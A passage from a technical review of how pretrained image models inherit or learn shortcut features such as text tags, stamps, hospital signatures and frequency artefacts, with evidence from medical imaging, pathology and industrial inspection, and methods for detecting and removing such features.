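| Smoothing | RadImageNet | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

RadImageNet did better on both artefacts, but its 0.22 with tags is still far worse than guessing.

The last column puts these differences on a common scale. Suppose scores for diseased and healthy scans follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the average diseased scan scores *m* standard deviations higher. If the artefact raises every healthy scan's score by *t* standard deviations, then

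AUC = Φ((*m* − *t*)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.84 requires *m* − *t* = 1.41, and an AUC of 0.02 requires −2.90, so fine-tuning with tags increased *t* by about 4.3. For RadImageNet the increase was 2.5. By this estimate, RadImageNet reduced the learned response to tags by less than half but reduced the response to smoothing by three quarters. The estimate assumes that the networks still recognised disease equally well. If a network that could rely on tags learned less about lungs, part of the shift comes from that instead.

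These results measure how readily a network learns a new shortcut from the target data, not whether it carries over an old feature. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that the two are connected. Letters help to identify some ImageNet classes, such as computer keyboards, so a network pretrained on ImageNet already has features that respond to a tag. In RadImageNet, tags are not consistently associated with any label. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't test it because the two datasets differ in so many other ways.

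The smoothing results hint more directly at inheritance. The first column of AUCs is for networks fine-tuned on scans without artefacts, so fine-tuning did not teach them to associate smoothing with disease. ImageNet and RadImageNet pretraining both gave an AUC of 0.84 when the healthy test scans had tags, which suggests that the networks were about equally good at the task. When the healthy scans were smoothed instead, the AUC was 0.83 with RadImageNet but 0.70 with ImageNet. The ImageNet network therefore seems to have been sensitive to smoothing before fine-tuning. Juodelyte and colleagues don't discuss this difference, and testing the same networks on unaltered scans would show how much of it comes from the smoothing.

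On X-rays, the networks trained from random weights seemed unaffected by the artefacts, but mainly because they tended to call every image healthy. On CT scans, where half the images showed disease, their performance fell about as much as that of the ImageNet networks. So ImageNet pretraining may not make a network more vulnerable to these shortcuts than no pretraining does. RadImageNet pretraining seems to provide some protection compared with ImageNet pretraining.

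This fits the finding by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that ordinary pretraining hardly helps when the target data contain a shortcut. RadImageNet is an exception, perhaps because the target datasets were small enough that the starting weights could still influence which features the networks learned. The CT networks had only 500 images for training and validation, and the X-ray networks for lung masses had 248.

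The protection was also uneven. For gender, the gap between the two sources was on average 0.12 smaller than for tags and smoothing, though still statistically significant. On X-rays, networks from both sources relied heavily on added noise. RadImageNet contains no X-rays, so its networks may never have learned to ignore the grain that noise produces in X-ray images. On CT scans, where noise appears as streaks, the RadImageNet networks were more robust.

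Juodelyte and colleagues report similar results for four convolutional architectures but did not test transformers. The artefacts changed the networks' predictions, which shows that the networks used them. The study did not measure harm in a clinic, where an artefact would rarely appear on every healthy patient's scan and on no one else's.

### Frequency preferences

To test whether the source data cause this difference, researchers have to change only the source data. *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2024) came close to doing this for artefacts such as noise and smoothing.

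They described images by spatial frequency. The gradual change in brightness across a lung is a low frequency, while fine grain is a high one. A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns of different frequencies and directions. The image's spectrum is the total strength of the patterns at each frequency.

They applied the same calculation to the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the loss. The spectrum of this gradient shows which frequencies the network is most sensitive to. The ImageNet network was most sensitive to medium and high frequencies, and the RadImageNet network was most sensitive to low ones.

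They then fine-tuned both networks on datasets of lung CT scans and knee MR scans, with 375 training images each. The peaks moved towards higher frequencies, but each network's spectrum still resembled the one it had before fine-tuning. Because both networks learned from the same target images, the remaining difference between them must come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues attribute it to the early layers, which previous research had found to change little during fine-tuning.

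The researchers added noise to the CT scans and smoothed the MR scans. These artefacts also consist mainly of medium and high frequencies. As in *Source Matters*, the ImageNet networks were more easily misled when the researchers moved the artefact to the opposite class.

A short calculation shows why the overlap might matter. For a small change δ to the image, the change in the loss is approximately the sum over all pixels of gradient × δ. In terms of frequencies, this sum can be no larger than

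(1/*N*) Σ |*G*(ω)| |*D*(ω)|,

where *N* is the number of pixels, and *G* and *D* are the Fourier transforms of the gradient and the change. Suppose there are only two frequency bands, and an artefact has a strength of 0.1 in the low band and 1 in the high band. For a network with sensitivities of 3 and 1, the sum is 1.3. For a network with sensitivities of 1 and 3, it is 3.1. The second network can therefore respond more than twice as strongly to the same artefact.

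This is only an upper limit on the response, because even when the spectra match, patterns that don't line up in position can cancel each other's effects. Lu and colleagues' second experiment is therefore more convincing.

In that experiment, they edited the source datasets to reverse the two preferences. They equalised the strength of all frequencies in the RadImageNet images, which makes fine detail much more prominent, and removed the high frequencies from the ImageNet images. They then pretrained networks on the edited images and fine-tuned them on the original scans. The results reversed as predicted, with the RadImageNet network learning the shortcut and the ImageNet network about as robust as the original RadImageNet network, or more so.

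This is good evidence that what a network learns in pretraining affects which shortcuts it uses after full adaptation. Frequency preference may not be the whole explanation, though. Because the images had lost their fine detail, the researchers had to merge ImageNet's 1,000 classes into three (living things, artefacts and everything else), and a network trained on such a coarse task may differ in other ways. But merging the classes doesn't explain why the RadImageNet network became worse.

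A frequency preference is also much broader than a watermark detector. It makes a network more likely to learn any shortcut made of fine detail, but it doesn't associate a particular pattern with a particular diagnosis. Lu and colleagues leave other shortcuts, such as printed markers and patient gender, to future work. Their results come from one architecture, ResNet-50, and from small target datasets. The preference might fade after fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of scans.

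### Accuracy and fairness

*How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan et al., 2023) found that models pretrained on medical images were more accurate than those pretrained on natural images but less fair across patient groups. Fine-tuning on balanced data removed only part of the fairness gap.

Performance gaps between groups are more direct evidence of harm than a surviving neuron is, because they involve wrong diagnoses for real patients' images. However, they are weaker evidence that the model inherited a feature from pretraining. The gap that remained after balancing may come from pretraining, but it could also arise because a disease is harder to see in some groups or because their images are of lower quality.

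One possible explanation is that medical pretraining gives a model more information about who the patient is. But Glocker and colleagues found that a network trained only on ImageNet photographs encoded race almost as well as one trained to find disease on chest X-rays, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. The adapted models may instead differ in how much they use that information. Testing this would require changing the demographic make-up of the medical source data while keeping the fine-tuning data the same, as Lu and colleagues did with frequencies.

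## What can go wrong in clinics and other safety-critical settings?

A model's response to printed text can lead to a wrong diagnosis when the text tracks disease at the hospitals that supplied the training images but not at the clinic that uses the model. Suppose that 20% of patients with ambiguous-looking lungs at the training hospitals have pneumonia. A portable machine prints its label on the X-rays of 60% of those who are ill and 10% of those who are healthy. The odds of pneumonia, given the label, are then

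(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.6 / 0.1) = 1.5,

which is a probability of 60%. Without the label, the probability is 10%.

A model that learns this link between the label and pneumonia, and reports pneumonia when its estimated probability is above 50%, will find 60% of the ill patients in this group and wrongly flag 10% of the healthy ones. Tests on other patients from the same hospitals will give the same figures. In those tests, the model will also outperform one that ignores the label, which would give everyone a probability of 20% and find nobody. But if a new clinic prints the label on every X-ray, the model will flag every healthy patient in the group, and if the clinic never prints it, the model will miss every ill one.

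Pretraining can contribute by making the label easier to learn as a shortcut, or by teaching the model a response to text that persists but is triggered only by the new clinic's images. The second problem is harder to catch because the developer's own images would not reveal it. Most of the medical evidence concerns the first.

### A COVID-19 classifier

In their 2024 preprint, Kauffmann and colleagues recreated the conditions of the early pandemic, when developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They combined 342 positive and 193 negative X-rays from a public GitHub collection that draws on many sources with 2,597 negative X-rays that a single hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collected between 1992 and 2015. They trained a linear classifier on the features of PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images.

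PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ROCO, a collection of captioned radiology images. CLIP responds strongly to text in photographs, but the preprint doesn't compare the two models on X-rays. PubMedCLIP's response to text could therefore come from CLIP's original training or from the fine-tuning.

The results on the test images were:

| Test images | With COVID-19 | Without | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
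|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 70 | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 70 | 25 | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH only | 0 | 45 | 100% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images (NIH has only negatives). A developer who looked only at the first row might consider the classifier promising. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the GitHub images are more like those a clinic would encounter, and that a false positive rate of 40% rules out using the classifier for diagnosis.

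The 40% error rate comes from 10 errors on 25 images, so its 95% confidence interval is 23% to 59%. Estimating such a rate to within five percentage points would take about 370 negative images. The two sources still clearly differ, since the classifier made no errors on the 45 NIH images, where the interval's upper limit is about 8%.

It is much less clear that PubMedCLIP caused the failure. In the training data, all 2,552 NIH images are negative, while 272 of the 440 GitHub images are positive. A classifier that recognised only which collection an image came from, and answered "COVID-19" for every GitHub image, would have a balanced accuracy of 96.9% on the training images and 82.1% on the test images. The real classifier scored 88.6% on the test images, only 6.5 points higher. Any source model whose features distinguish the two collections could have produced a similar failure, because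 the shortcut improves accuracy on the target data.

Kauffmann and colleagues have evidence that PubMedCLIP responded to printed annotations before they trained the classifier. They applied the explanation method BiLRP to pairs of COVID-19 X-rays and found that much of the similarity came from annotations in both images. A related method showed that the finished classifier also relied on annotations, and that those in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. The annotations on negative GitHub images differ from those on the NIH images, which would explain why the classifier often labeled the negative GitHub images positive.

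The evidence therefore suggests that the classifier inherited its response to text from the source model and learned how to use it from the target data. To measure the contribution of each, the researchers would have needed to repeat the experiment with a source model that doesn't respond to text, or paint out the annotations and count the false positives again. The preprint reports neither test.

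### Stamped X-rays and clean retraining

*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* comes closer to testing the second case, in which the unwanted response comes entirely from earlier training. The researchers stamped chest X-rays with symbols that usually matched the diagnosis. They trained one ResNet-50 to predict the diagnoses and another to match the X-rays to their written reports. They then trained both further on about 2,200 unstamped X-rays from a different hospital, as a clinic might do when it adopts someone else's model.

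The test set had 234 X-rays. In one version the researchers stamped only the patients with the disease, and in another only those without it. The AUCs, averaged over five diagnoses, were:

| Network | No stamps | Stamps on diseased patients | Stamps on healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on diagnoses, before clean data | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Trained on diagnoses, after clean data | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
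| Trained on reports, before clean data | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Trained on reports, after clean data | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |
| Trained on diagnoses, never stamped | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Trained on reports, never stamped | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |

Further training on clean data barely affected the first network's reliance on the stamps. An AUC of 0.012 means that the network ranked a healthy patient with a stamp above a diseased patient without one in almost 99% of pairs. The same network had an AUC of 0.814 on unstamped X-rays, so a clinic that tested it on its own unstamped images would have little reason to suspect a problem. The networks in the last two rows, which never trained on stamps, were unaffected by them. These results are good evidence that an unwanted response can survive further training on medical images and control the predictions afterwards.

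Several conditions made persistence likely. The diagnoses stayed the same, the clean dataset was small, and the learning rate was a tenth of the original. The stamps were also very informative. In the original training data, 81% of diseased patients had the matching symbol, compared with 9% of healthy patients, so the symbol alone would give an AUC of 0.86, about as good as reading the lungs. The researchers acknowledge that associations in real datasets are usually weaker.

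The other main result favours pretraining on images and text. After training on clean data, the network pretrained this way reached 0.648 with misleading stamps, compared with 0.012 for the other network. The 0.648 was still much worse than the 0.819 reached by the network that never trained on stamps.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair to the network trained on diagnoses. It kept its old last layer, including the weights that linked stamps to diagnoses, while the network trained on reports got a new one. In ordinary transfer learning both would get a new last layer, which might narrow the gap. The researchers also trained only one network of each kind.

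PubMedCLIP also learned from images and text, but printed annotations misled the classifier built on it. The captions may explain the difference, because captions in a radiology collection may refer to letters or arrows in the image, whereas hospital reports never mention a stamp added by an experimenter.

### Chest drains and scanners

Medical images also contain real objects that reveal a diagnosis. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a model can do well by detecting drains. Such a model would find patients doctors have already treated and do worse on those who still need a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two large X-ray datasets fell when the researchers excluded images with drains.

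In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for this shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They froze its ResNet-50, attached a linear classifier after each of the 16 blocks and another at the end, and trained all 17 to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH's X-rays. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without them.

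This gap of 0.028 is small compared with that of an earlier network that Pedersen and colleagues cite, which had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. The gap is also hard to interpret, because drains can't help to rank patients who all have them or all lack them. A more direct test would add a drain to an X-ray, or remove one, and measure the change in the prediction.

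The labels for drains are another problem. People labelled drains in the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, but a neural network labelled them in the rest. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five X-rays and found that three had a drain despite a "no drain" label. Other X-rays may be labelled as having a drain when they don't. The table of test images lists drains in 46% of the patients without a collapsed lung, which seems far too many for a device with such specific uses.

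Pedersen and colleagues used the 17 classifiers to compare confidence at different depths, defining confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. In previous experiments with artificial marks, networks had picked up diffuse noise in early layers and local marks, such as a red square, in later ones. In MedCLIP, confidence on the NIH images stayed low until block 13 and then rose sharply for patients with collapsed lungs. The researchers take this as a sign of a local shortcut such as a drain.

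But confidence rose at block 13 in patients with and without drains. A collapsed lung is a fairly local pattern, so a model that recognised the disease correctly might show the same rise. The depth at which confidence rises is therefore weak evidence about which feature caused the rise.

They also found that the predicted probabilities were unreliable. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% probability of disease have the disease. The NIH classifier was overconfident, but this could happen without a shortcut. Only 3.1% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, compared with 10.4% of the test images, and such a change can make the probabilities wrong even if the classifier uses only the lungs.

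A Spanish dataset in the same study contains a real correlation between equipment and disease. In its training images, 219 of 34,439 X-rays from Philips machines showed a collapsed lung, compared with 29 of 34,683 from another manufacturer's machines. The disease was about 7.6 times as common on Philips images, so a model that recognised the machine could use it as a helpful but misleading clue. Confidence rose in the early layers, as it had for diffuse noise. However, the test set had only four positive images from the second manufacturer, whose images also carry a printed "R". Pedersen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the machines' noise or the letter is responsible.

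Like the COVID-19 experiment, this experiment combines frozen features with new training data that may reward a shortcut. It doesn't show how much MedCLIP contributed, because the researchers didn't train the same classifiers on features from another source model.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

The best recent evidence of a widespread unwanted feature in medical source models comes from pathology. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory stains and scans. Differences in stain and scanner give each hospital's slides a recognisable appearance. Developers pretrain foundation models on large collections of these slides, and others train small classifiers on the models' features.

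De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 small patches of tissue, covering five kinds of cancer and five medical centres. A linear classifier on the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer with 83.0%.

They also measured how each model arranges the patches. For every patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated

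robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre).

If an average patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at about 1.2.

These results concern whether information about the centre is present, but de Jong and colleagues also looked at errors. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. If the centre made no difference, one in five of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is more convincing than the accuracy at identifying centres, because patches from the same slide can make centres easier to identify, whereas a neighbour with a different cancer can't come from the same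 slide.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) found the problem in all 20 models they tested on PathoROB, a larger benchmark that uses tissue from 34 medical centres. They also reported that weak robustness can cause serious diagnostic errors in classifiers built on these models. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and tended to be higher for models with more training data (a correlation of 0.692).

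BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose researchers took part in the study, describes one of these errors from an experiment. A classifier had learned a spurious association between a hospital's signature and healthy tissue, so it confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

Some of the PathoROB researchers work for Aignostics, a company that develops its own pathology model and promotes it partly for its robustness. The benchmark's data and code are public, and other groups have found similar weaknesses. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), the version published in June, also covers predictions for whole slides, searches for similar cases and clustering.

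A whole slide contains thousands of patches, so errors on single patches might average out. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*. They froze six pathology models and trained whole-slide classifiers on data from two hospitals, varying how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis. They measured the strength of this link with Cramér's V, which is 0 if hospital and diagnosis are unrelated and 1 if the hospital determines the diagnosis. If 75 of 100 slides from one hospital are malignant and 25 of 100 from the other, V is 0.5. V was always 0 in the test slides.

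As V rose in the training data, accuracy on the test slides fell in most combinations of model and dataset. Carretero and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. If accuracy is 90%, 88%, 84%, 75% and 50% at five evenly spaced values of V, the area is

0.25 × (90/2 + 88 + 84 + 75 + 50/2) = 79.25.

The areas for one of their two methods of combining patches were:

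| Source model | Pretrained with text? | Skin | Breast cancer in lymph nodes | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | Yes | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| KEEP | Yes | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | No | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | No | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| H-Optimus-1 | No | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Kaiko | No | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

On breast and lung slides, the two models pretrained with text did far better than the others. Such models were also among the most robust in the PathoROB results. But KEEP performed close to chance on the lymph nodes, and pretraining with text made no consistent difference on skin. The area also reflects both accuracy and robustness, so part of any advantage may come from better recognition of the cancer rather than greater robustness.

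In this experiment, the source models provide information about the hospital, and the target data determine whether the classifier uses it. At high values of V, the classifier gains little during training by relying on the tissue rather than the hospital. Carretero and colleagues deliberately left staining differences uncorrected, so a developer who corrects them first might see a smaller effect.

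Correcting the features afterwards with ComBat, a statistical method that removes average differences between hospitals, raised the area in only 14 of 48 combinations and lowered it in the other 34. Further training may work better if it targets the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that a small update to existing models improved performance on most of the tasks tested.

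### Industrial inspection

Factories use similar models to find defective products. One method, PatchCore, runs pictures of good products through a frozen, pretrained network and stores the features of their patches in a memory bank. It then compares the patches of each new picture with the bank, and gives the picture the score

score = largest value, over all patches, of the distance to the nearest stored patch.

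Suppose the patches of a scratched bottle are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 from the bank. The bottle's score is the largest distance, 1.4, so an inspector who rejects anything above 1.0 will catch it. If a software change softens the scratch and reduces that distance to 0.9, the bottle will pass.

Kauffmann and colleagues made a change of this kind. They replaced a crude method of shrinking the pictures with a better one that smooths fine detail, and left the products the same. PatchCore's average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The F1 score combines missed defects with false alarms:

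F1 = 2 × (defects found) / (2 × defects found + false alarms + missed defects).

The preprint doesn't report what share of defects PatchCore missed. If there were no false alarms, the fall in F1 would mean that this share rose from about 15% to 26%.

The better resizing method removes high-frequency detail, which the detector partly relied on. When the researchers blurred the input, PatchCore's score rose from 0.92 to 0.97 with the old method and was 0.96 with the new one. The smaller gap is to be expected, because blurring makes the two kinds of picture more alike. The rise with the old method is better evidence that fine detail had been misleading the detector.

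Sensitivity to fine detail could be inherited from pretraining, since Lu and colleagues found that an ImageNet network was most sensitive to medium and high frequencies. But this failure can also occur without pretraining. When a simpler detector compared pixels directly, with no pretrained network, its score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The averages cover only five of the dataset's fifteen product types, and this simpler detector had initially done well on all five.

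The result matters mainly for maintenance. A routine software update that improves image quality can make a detector worse, and tests on images taken before the update won't reveal the problem.

### One source model, many products

Developers often build many products on the same source model, so the products' failures can be correlated. Suppose each source model has a 5% chance of responding to a common hospital marking, and that this response would make any product built on it unsafe. If 20 products use 20 independently developed source models, on average one is unsafe, and any two given products have a 0.25% chance of both being unsafe. If all 20 use the same source model, the average is still one, but there's a 5% chance that all 20 are unsafe. A hospital that uses one of these products to check another would gain little protection against this failure.

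Whether a flaw in the source model reaches the product depends on how the developer adapts the model, although the calculation assumes that it always does. With CONCH as the source model and the same lymph node slides, Carretero and colleagues' two methods of combining patches gave areas of 79.1 and 66.2. With KEEP on skin slides, the second method did better, with 87.6 against 82.0. Testing one product is therefore limited evidence about another, even if both use the same source model.

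A shared flaw may also remain in a foundation model until its next release, even after the developers learn of it. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that retraining a foundation model is expensive, and that correcting each product separately means repeating the work for every new task. They therefore favour correcting the foundation model itself. This would benefit every later product, but products that already contain the old weights would still need an update.

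All of these medical experiments used archived images, so they measure the errors a model would make, not injuries to patients. Tracing an injury to an inherited feature would require evidence that a doctor acted on a wrong prediction, that the feature caused that prediction, and that the feature came from pretraining. The last of these is especially hard to establish outside a laboratory.

*OpenMidnight* (2026), which presents an open pathology model, nonetheless warns that uneven performance across patient groups, institutions and imaging conditions could cause harm if people use such models without adequate validation. It cites an August 2026 discussion paper in which the US Food and Drug Administration asked for feedback on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Validation should report results separately for each source of images, because an overall rate can hide large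 differences between sources. The COVID-19 classifier had a false positive rate of 14% overall, but 40% on one source and 0% on the other.

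## How can an inherited feature be found and removed?

A developer who suspects that a model responds to a particular pattern can overlay that pattern on test images and count how many predictions change. Patterns that nobody suspects are harder to find, and most remedies work only once someone has identified the pattern.

### Testing for a suspected feature

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an adapted model has inherited a response to watermarks. In this hypothetical test, the model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images without watermarks. The developer then adds a watermark to copies of those 900 images and runs the model on the copies. If it misclassifies 90 of them, the attack success rate (ASR) is 10%.

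The next step is to repeat the test on a model trained from scratch on the same target data. If this model also classifies 900 images correctly and 27 of those predictions flip, its ASR is 3%. The 7-point difference may be due to inheritance. Its 95% confidence interval is about 4.7 to 9.3 points. This interval doesn't include the variation between training runs, so the developer should train several models of each kind.

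The pretrained model might also be more sensitive to overlays in general. To check, the developer can scramble the watermark's strokes so that it covers the same area with the same contrast but no longer looks like writing. Suppose the scrambled version flips 60 of the pretrained model's predictions and 24 of the other model's. The real watermark then flips 30 more predictions than the scrambled one in the pretrained model (3.3 points) and 3 more in the other (0.3 points). Only about 3 points of the original 7-point gap between the models would be specific to writing.

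Comparing the two models on images that both classify correctly is safer, because they may get different images right. The difference could also arise because the target data contain text that predicts the label and the pretrained model learned this shortcut more easily. Searching the target images for text would help rule this out, but a source model that never saw the watermark is a better comparison if one is available.

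It also helps to check which classes the model wrongly predicts. When Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo like those found on garbage trucks to every truck image, 55.1% of the CLIP-based classifier's errors were predictions of "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other models. If the logo had only damaged the images, the CLIP-based classifier's errors would probably not have been so concentrated in one class.

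To estimate harm, the developer needs to know how often the pattern appears in deployment. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, tested models on two copies of the same images, one clean and one with the pattern on every image. If a share *p* of images has the pattern, regardless of class, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − *p*) × (clean accuracy) + *p* × (accuracy with the pattern).

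In the invented example, the clean accuracy is 90%. If the watermark also corrects 10 of the 100 predictions that were wrong, the accuracy with the watermark is 82%. A clinic where 5% of images have the watermark would have 89.6% accuracy, which is hard to distinguish from 90% in routine monitoring. A clinic that puts it on every image would have 82% accuracy.

### DORA

The overlay test can't find a pattern that nobody thought to overlay. DORA, the method that led Bykov and colleagues to neuron 768 in the chest X-ray network, starts from the neurons instead. It generates several images that excite each neuron as strongly as possible, then records how strongly every neuron in the layer responds to them. The average responses to neuron *i*'s images form a vector *rᵢ*. The distance between two neurons is

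*d*(*i*, *j*) = √( (1 − cos(*rᵢ*, *rⱼ*)) / 2 ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

Suppose a layer has two fur detectors and a text detector, with vectors (5, 4, 0), (4, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5). The fur detectors excite each other, so they are 0.11 apart, while each is 0.71 from the text detector. In a real layer with hundreds of neurons, an algorithm flags the ones that are unusually far from their neighbours, and a person then inspects the images that excite them.

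Generated images don't require the source model's training data, which developers often can't obtain. A generated image showed that one neuron in CLIP detects *Star Wars* imagery. The ImageNet photographs that activated the neuron most were misleading because ImageNet contains no *Star Wars* images.

In ResNet-18, DORA flagged about 1% of the 512 neurons in the layer below the class scores. One of these neurons separated images with Chinese characters from images without them with an AUC of 0.94, and its nearest neighbours also responded to the characters. In MobileNetV2, another ImageNet network, four of the 13 flagged neurons were associated with images resembling Chinese writing.

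An unusual neuron isn't necessarily spurious. DORA flagged six neurons in CLIP, and the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds. Bykov and colleagues could not conclude that the other five were undesirable, because they seemed to detect rare but natural things.

DORA can also miss features. At a 1% threshold, it found neuron 768 in DenseNet-121 but missed the Latin-text neuron 427. That neuron appeared only when the researchers raised the threshold to 3.5%, which gave them 35 neurons to inspect. Someone searching for an unknown feature wouldn't know how far to raise the threshold.

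Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that a widespread artefact might go undetected because it would no longer look unusual. In ResNet-18, the algorithm compared each neuron with its 20 nearest neighbours, so a group of many more than 20 watermark detectors could be classed as normal. A neuron that responds to both ribs and text is also hard to classify. A successful search shows only that a feature is present, so an overlay test is still needed to find out whether the model uses it.

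### BiLRP

BiLRP, which Kauffmann and colleagues used on CLIP and PubMedCLIP, explains why a model represents two images as similar. The similarity is the sum, over all features *k*, of the product of the two activations:

similarity = Σₖ Φₖ(*x*) Φₖ(*x*′).

An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards through the network to divide each activation among the regions of its image. If *Rᵢ*(*k*, *x*) is the part of feature *k* that LRP assigns to region *i*, the contribution of region *i* in one image and region *j* in the other is

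BiLRP(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *Rᵢ*(*k*, *x*) × *Rⱼ*(*k*, *x*′).

For example, suppose a model has only a truck feature and a text feature. In one photograph, the truck contributes 2 to the truck feature and the logo contributes 3 to the text feature. In the other, they contribute 1 and 2. The similarity is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. The model correctly rates the photographs as similar, but the logos account for 6 of the 8, or three quarters of the similarity.

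This analysis needs no labels or target task, so a developer can apply it to a source model before adapting the model. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't need to know which collection an X-ray came from to see that annotations made the COVID-19 images similar.

The BiLRP analysis required images that contained annotations. On a collection without watermarks, it would not reveal a watermark detector, because the detector would not activate. BiLRP also explains the similarities computed by the source model, but an adapted classifier may give the text features little weight.

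Maps that highlight image regions can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size, its position or the colours of the image, and they can't highlight something that is absent (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*). If a classifier relies on the size of a cell, for example, the map will highlight the cell, as it would for a correct classifier.

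Their alternative is to have an image generator alter a picture until the classifier changes its answer, so that a person can see what had to change. For a classifier of smiling faces, the generator changed a copyright tag instead of the mouth. For a classifier of follicles in rat ovaries, it changed the follicle's size instead of the layers of cells that define its type. Unlike DORA and BiLRP, this method establishes that the adapted model uses the features it reveals. But a generator trained only on unmarked X-rays is unlikely to draw a Chinese watermark, so this method may also miss an inherited feature that is absent from the target data.

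### Leaving out or removing detectors

Once a developer has identified the pattern, the simplest remedy for a frozen source model is to leave the features most sensitive to it out of the new last layer. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues ranked the features of DenseNet-161 by how well each separates images with Chinese characters from images without them. They then trained new last layers for Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, leaving out more of the top-ranked features each time.

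Leaving out the top 0.5% of the layer's 2,208 features, or 11 features, greatly reduced the new classifier's dependence on the characters. Leaving out up to 10%, or about 220, had no significant effect on accuracy.

Dependence here means the best separation of marked from plain images that any of the 256 class scores achieved. As with the ImageNet classes, a score can separate these images without changing any prediction, so an overlay test would still be useful. The method also relies on the other layers staying frozen, because with full fine-tuning the network could build a new text detector from earlier layers that still respond to strokes.

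Kauffmann and colleagues intervened earlier in the network. They removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that respond most to text, where a feature map is the output of one filter across the whole image. They then measured the accuracy of truck classifiers built on the altered model:

| Feature maps removed | Trucks, original (%) | Trucks, logo on all (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
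| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five maps restored all the accuracy lost on trucks with logos without lowering accuracy on the original images. Removing 20 lowered both scores to 81.2%, so some of those maps must have carried information about trucks. The test set has 400 images, so removing five maps gained 18 images and removing 20 lost about 15. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one kind of logo. Classifying trucks rarely requires reading, so the test wouldn't reveal any harm to tasks that do.

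### Correcting for a known artefact

Deleting a neuron or feature map also deletes anything useful it detects. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) developed Class Artifact Compensation, a group of methods that target the artefact more directly. They first searched large datasets for artefacts by statistically analysing explanation maps, then reduced the model's response to those artefacts by either training it further or inserting an extra layer into the trained network.

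The extra layer can work by projection. Suppose **v** is the direction, with length 1, in which the activations **h** move when the artefact appears, and **m** is the average activation on clean images. The layer replaces **h** with

**h**′ = **h** − (**v** · (**h** − **m**)) **v**.

If **h** is (3, 5), **v** is (0, 1) and **m** is (2, 1), the result is (3, 1). The first activation is unchanged, and the second is set to its clean average, 1. The edit requires no retraining, but it erases any useful differences between images along **v**.

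Anders and colleagues analysed artefacts in ImageNet and in collections of faces and skin lesions, and they report that their methods significantly reduced Clever Hans behaviour. However, Bykov and colleagues note that this search for artefacts takes considerable human supervision and may miss those that vary in shape or position.

### Retraining on generated counterexamples

Bender and colleagues use their altered images to correct the classifier as well as to find its shortcuts. A teacher, which may be a person, compares each original image with its altered copy. If the classifier changed its answer but the real feature is the same, the copy goes into the training data with its original label. For example, a smiling face whose copyright tag has changed keeps the label "smiling". The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats.

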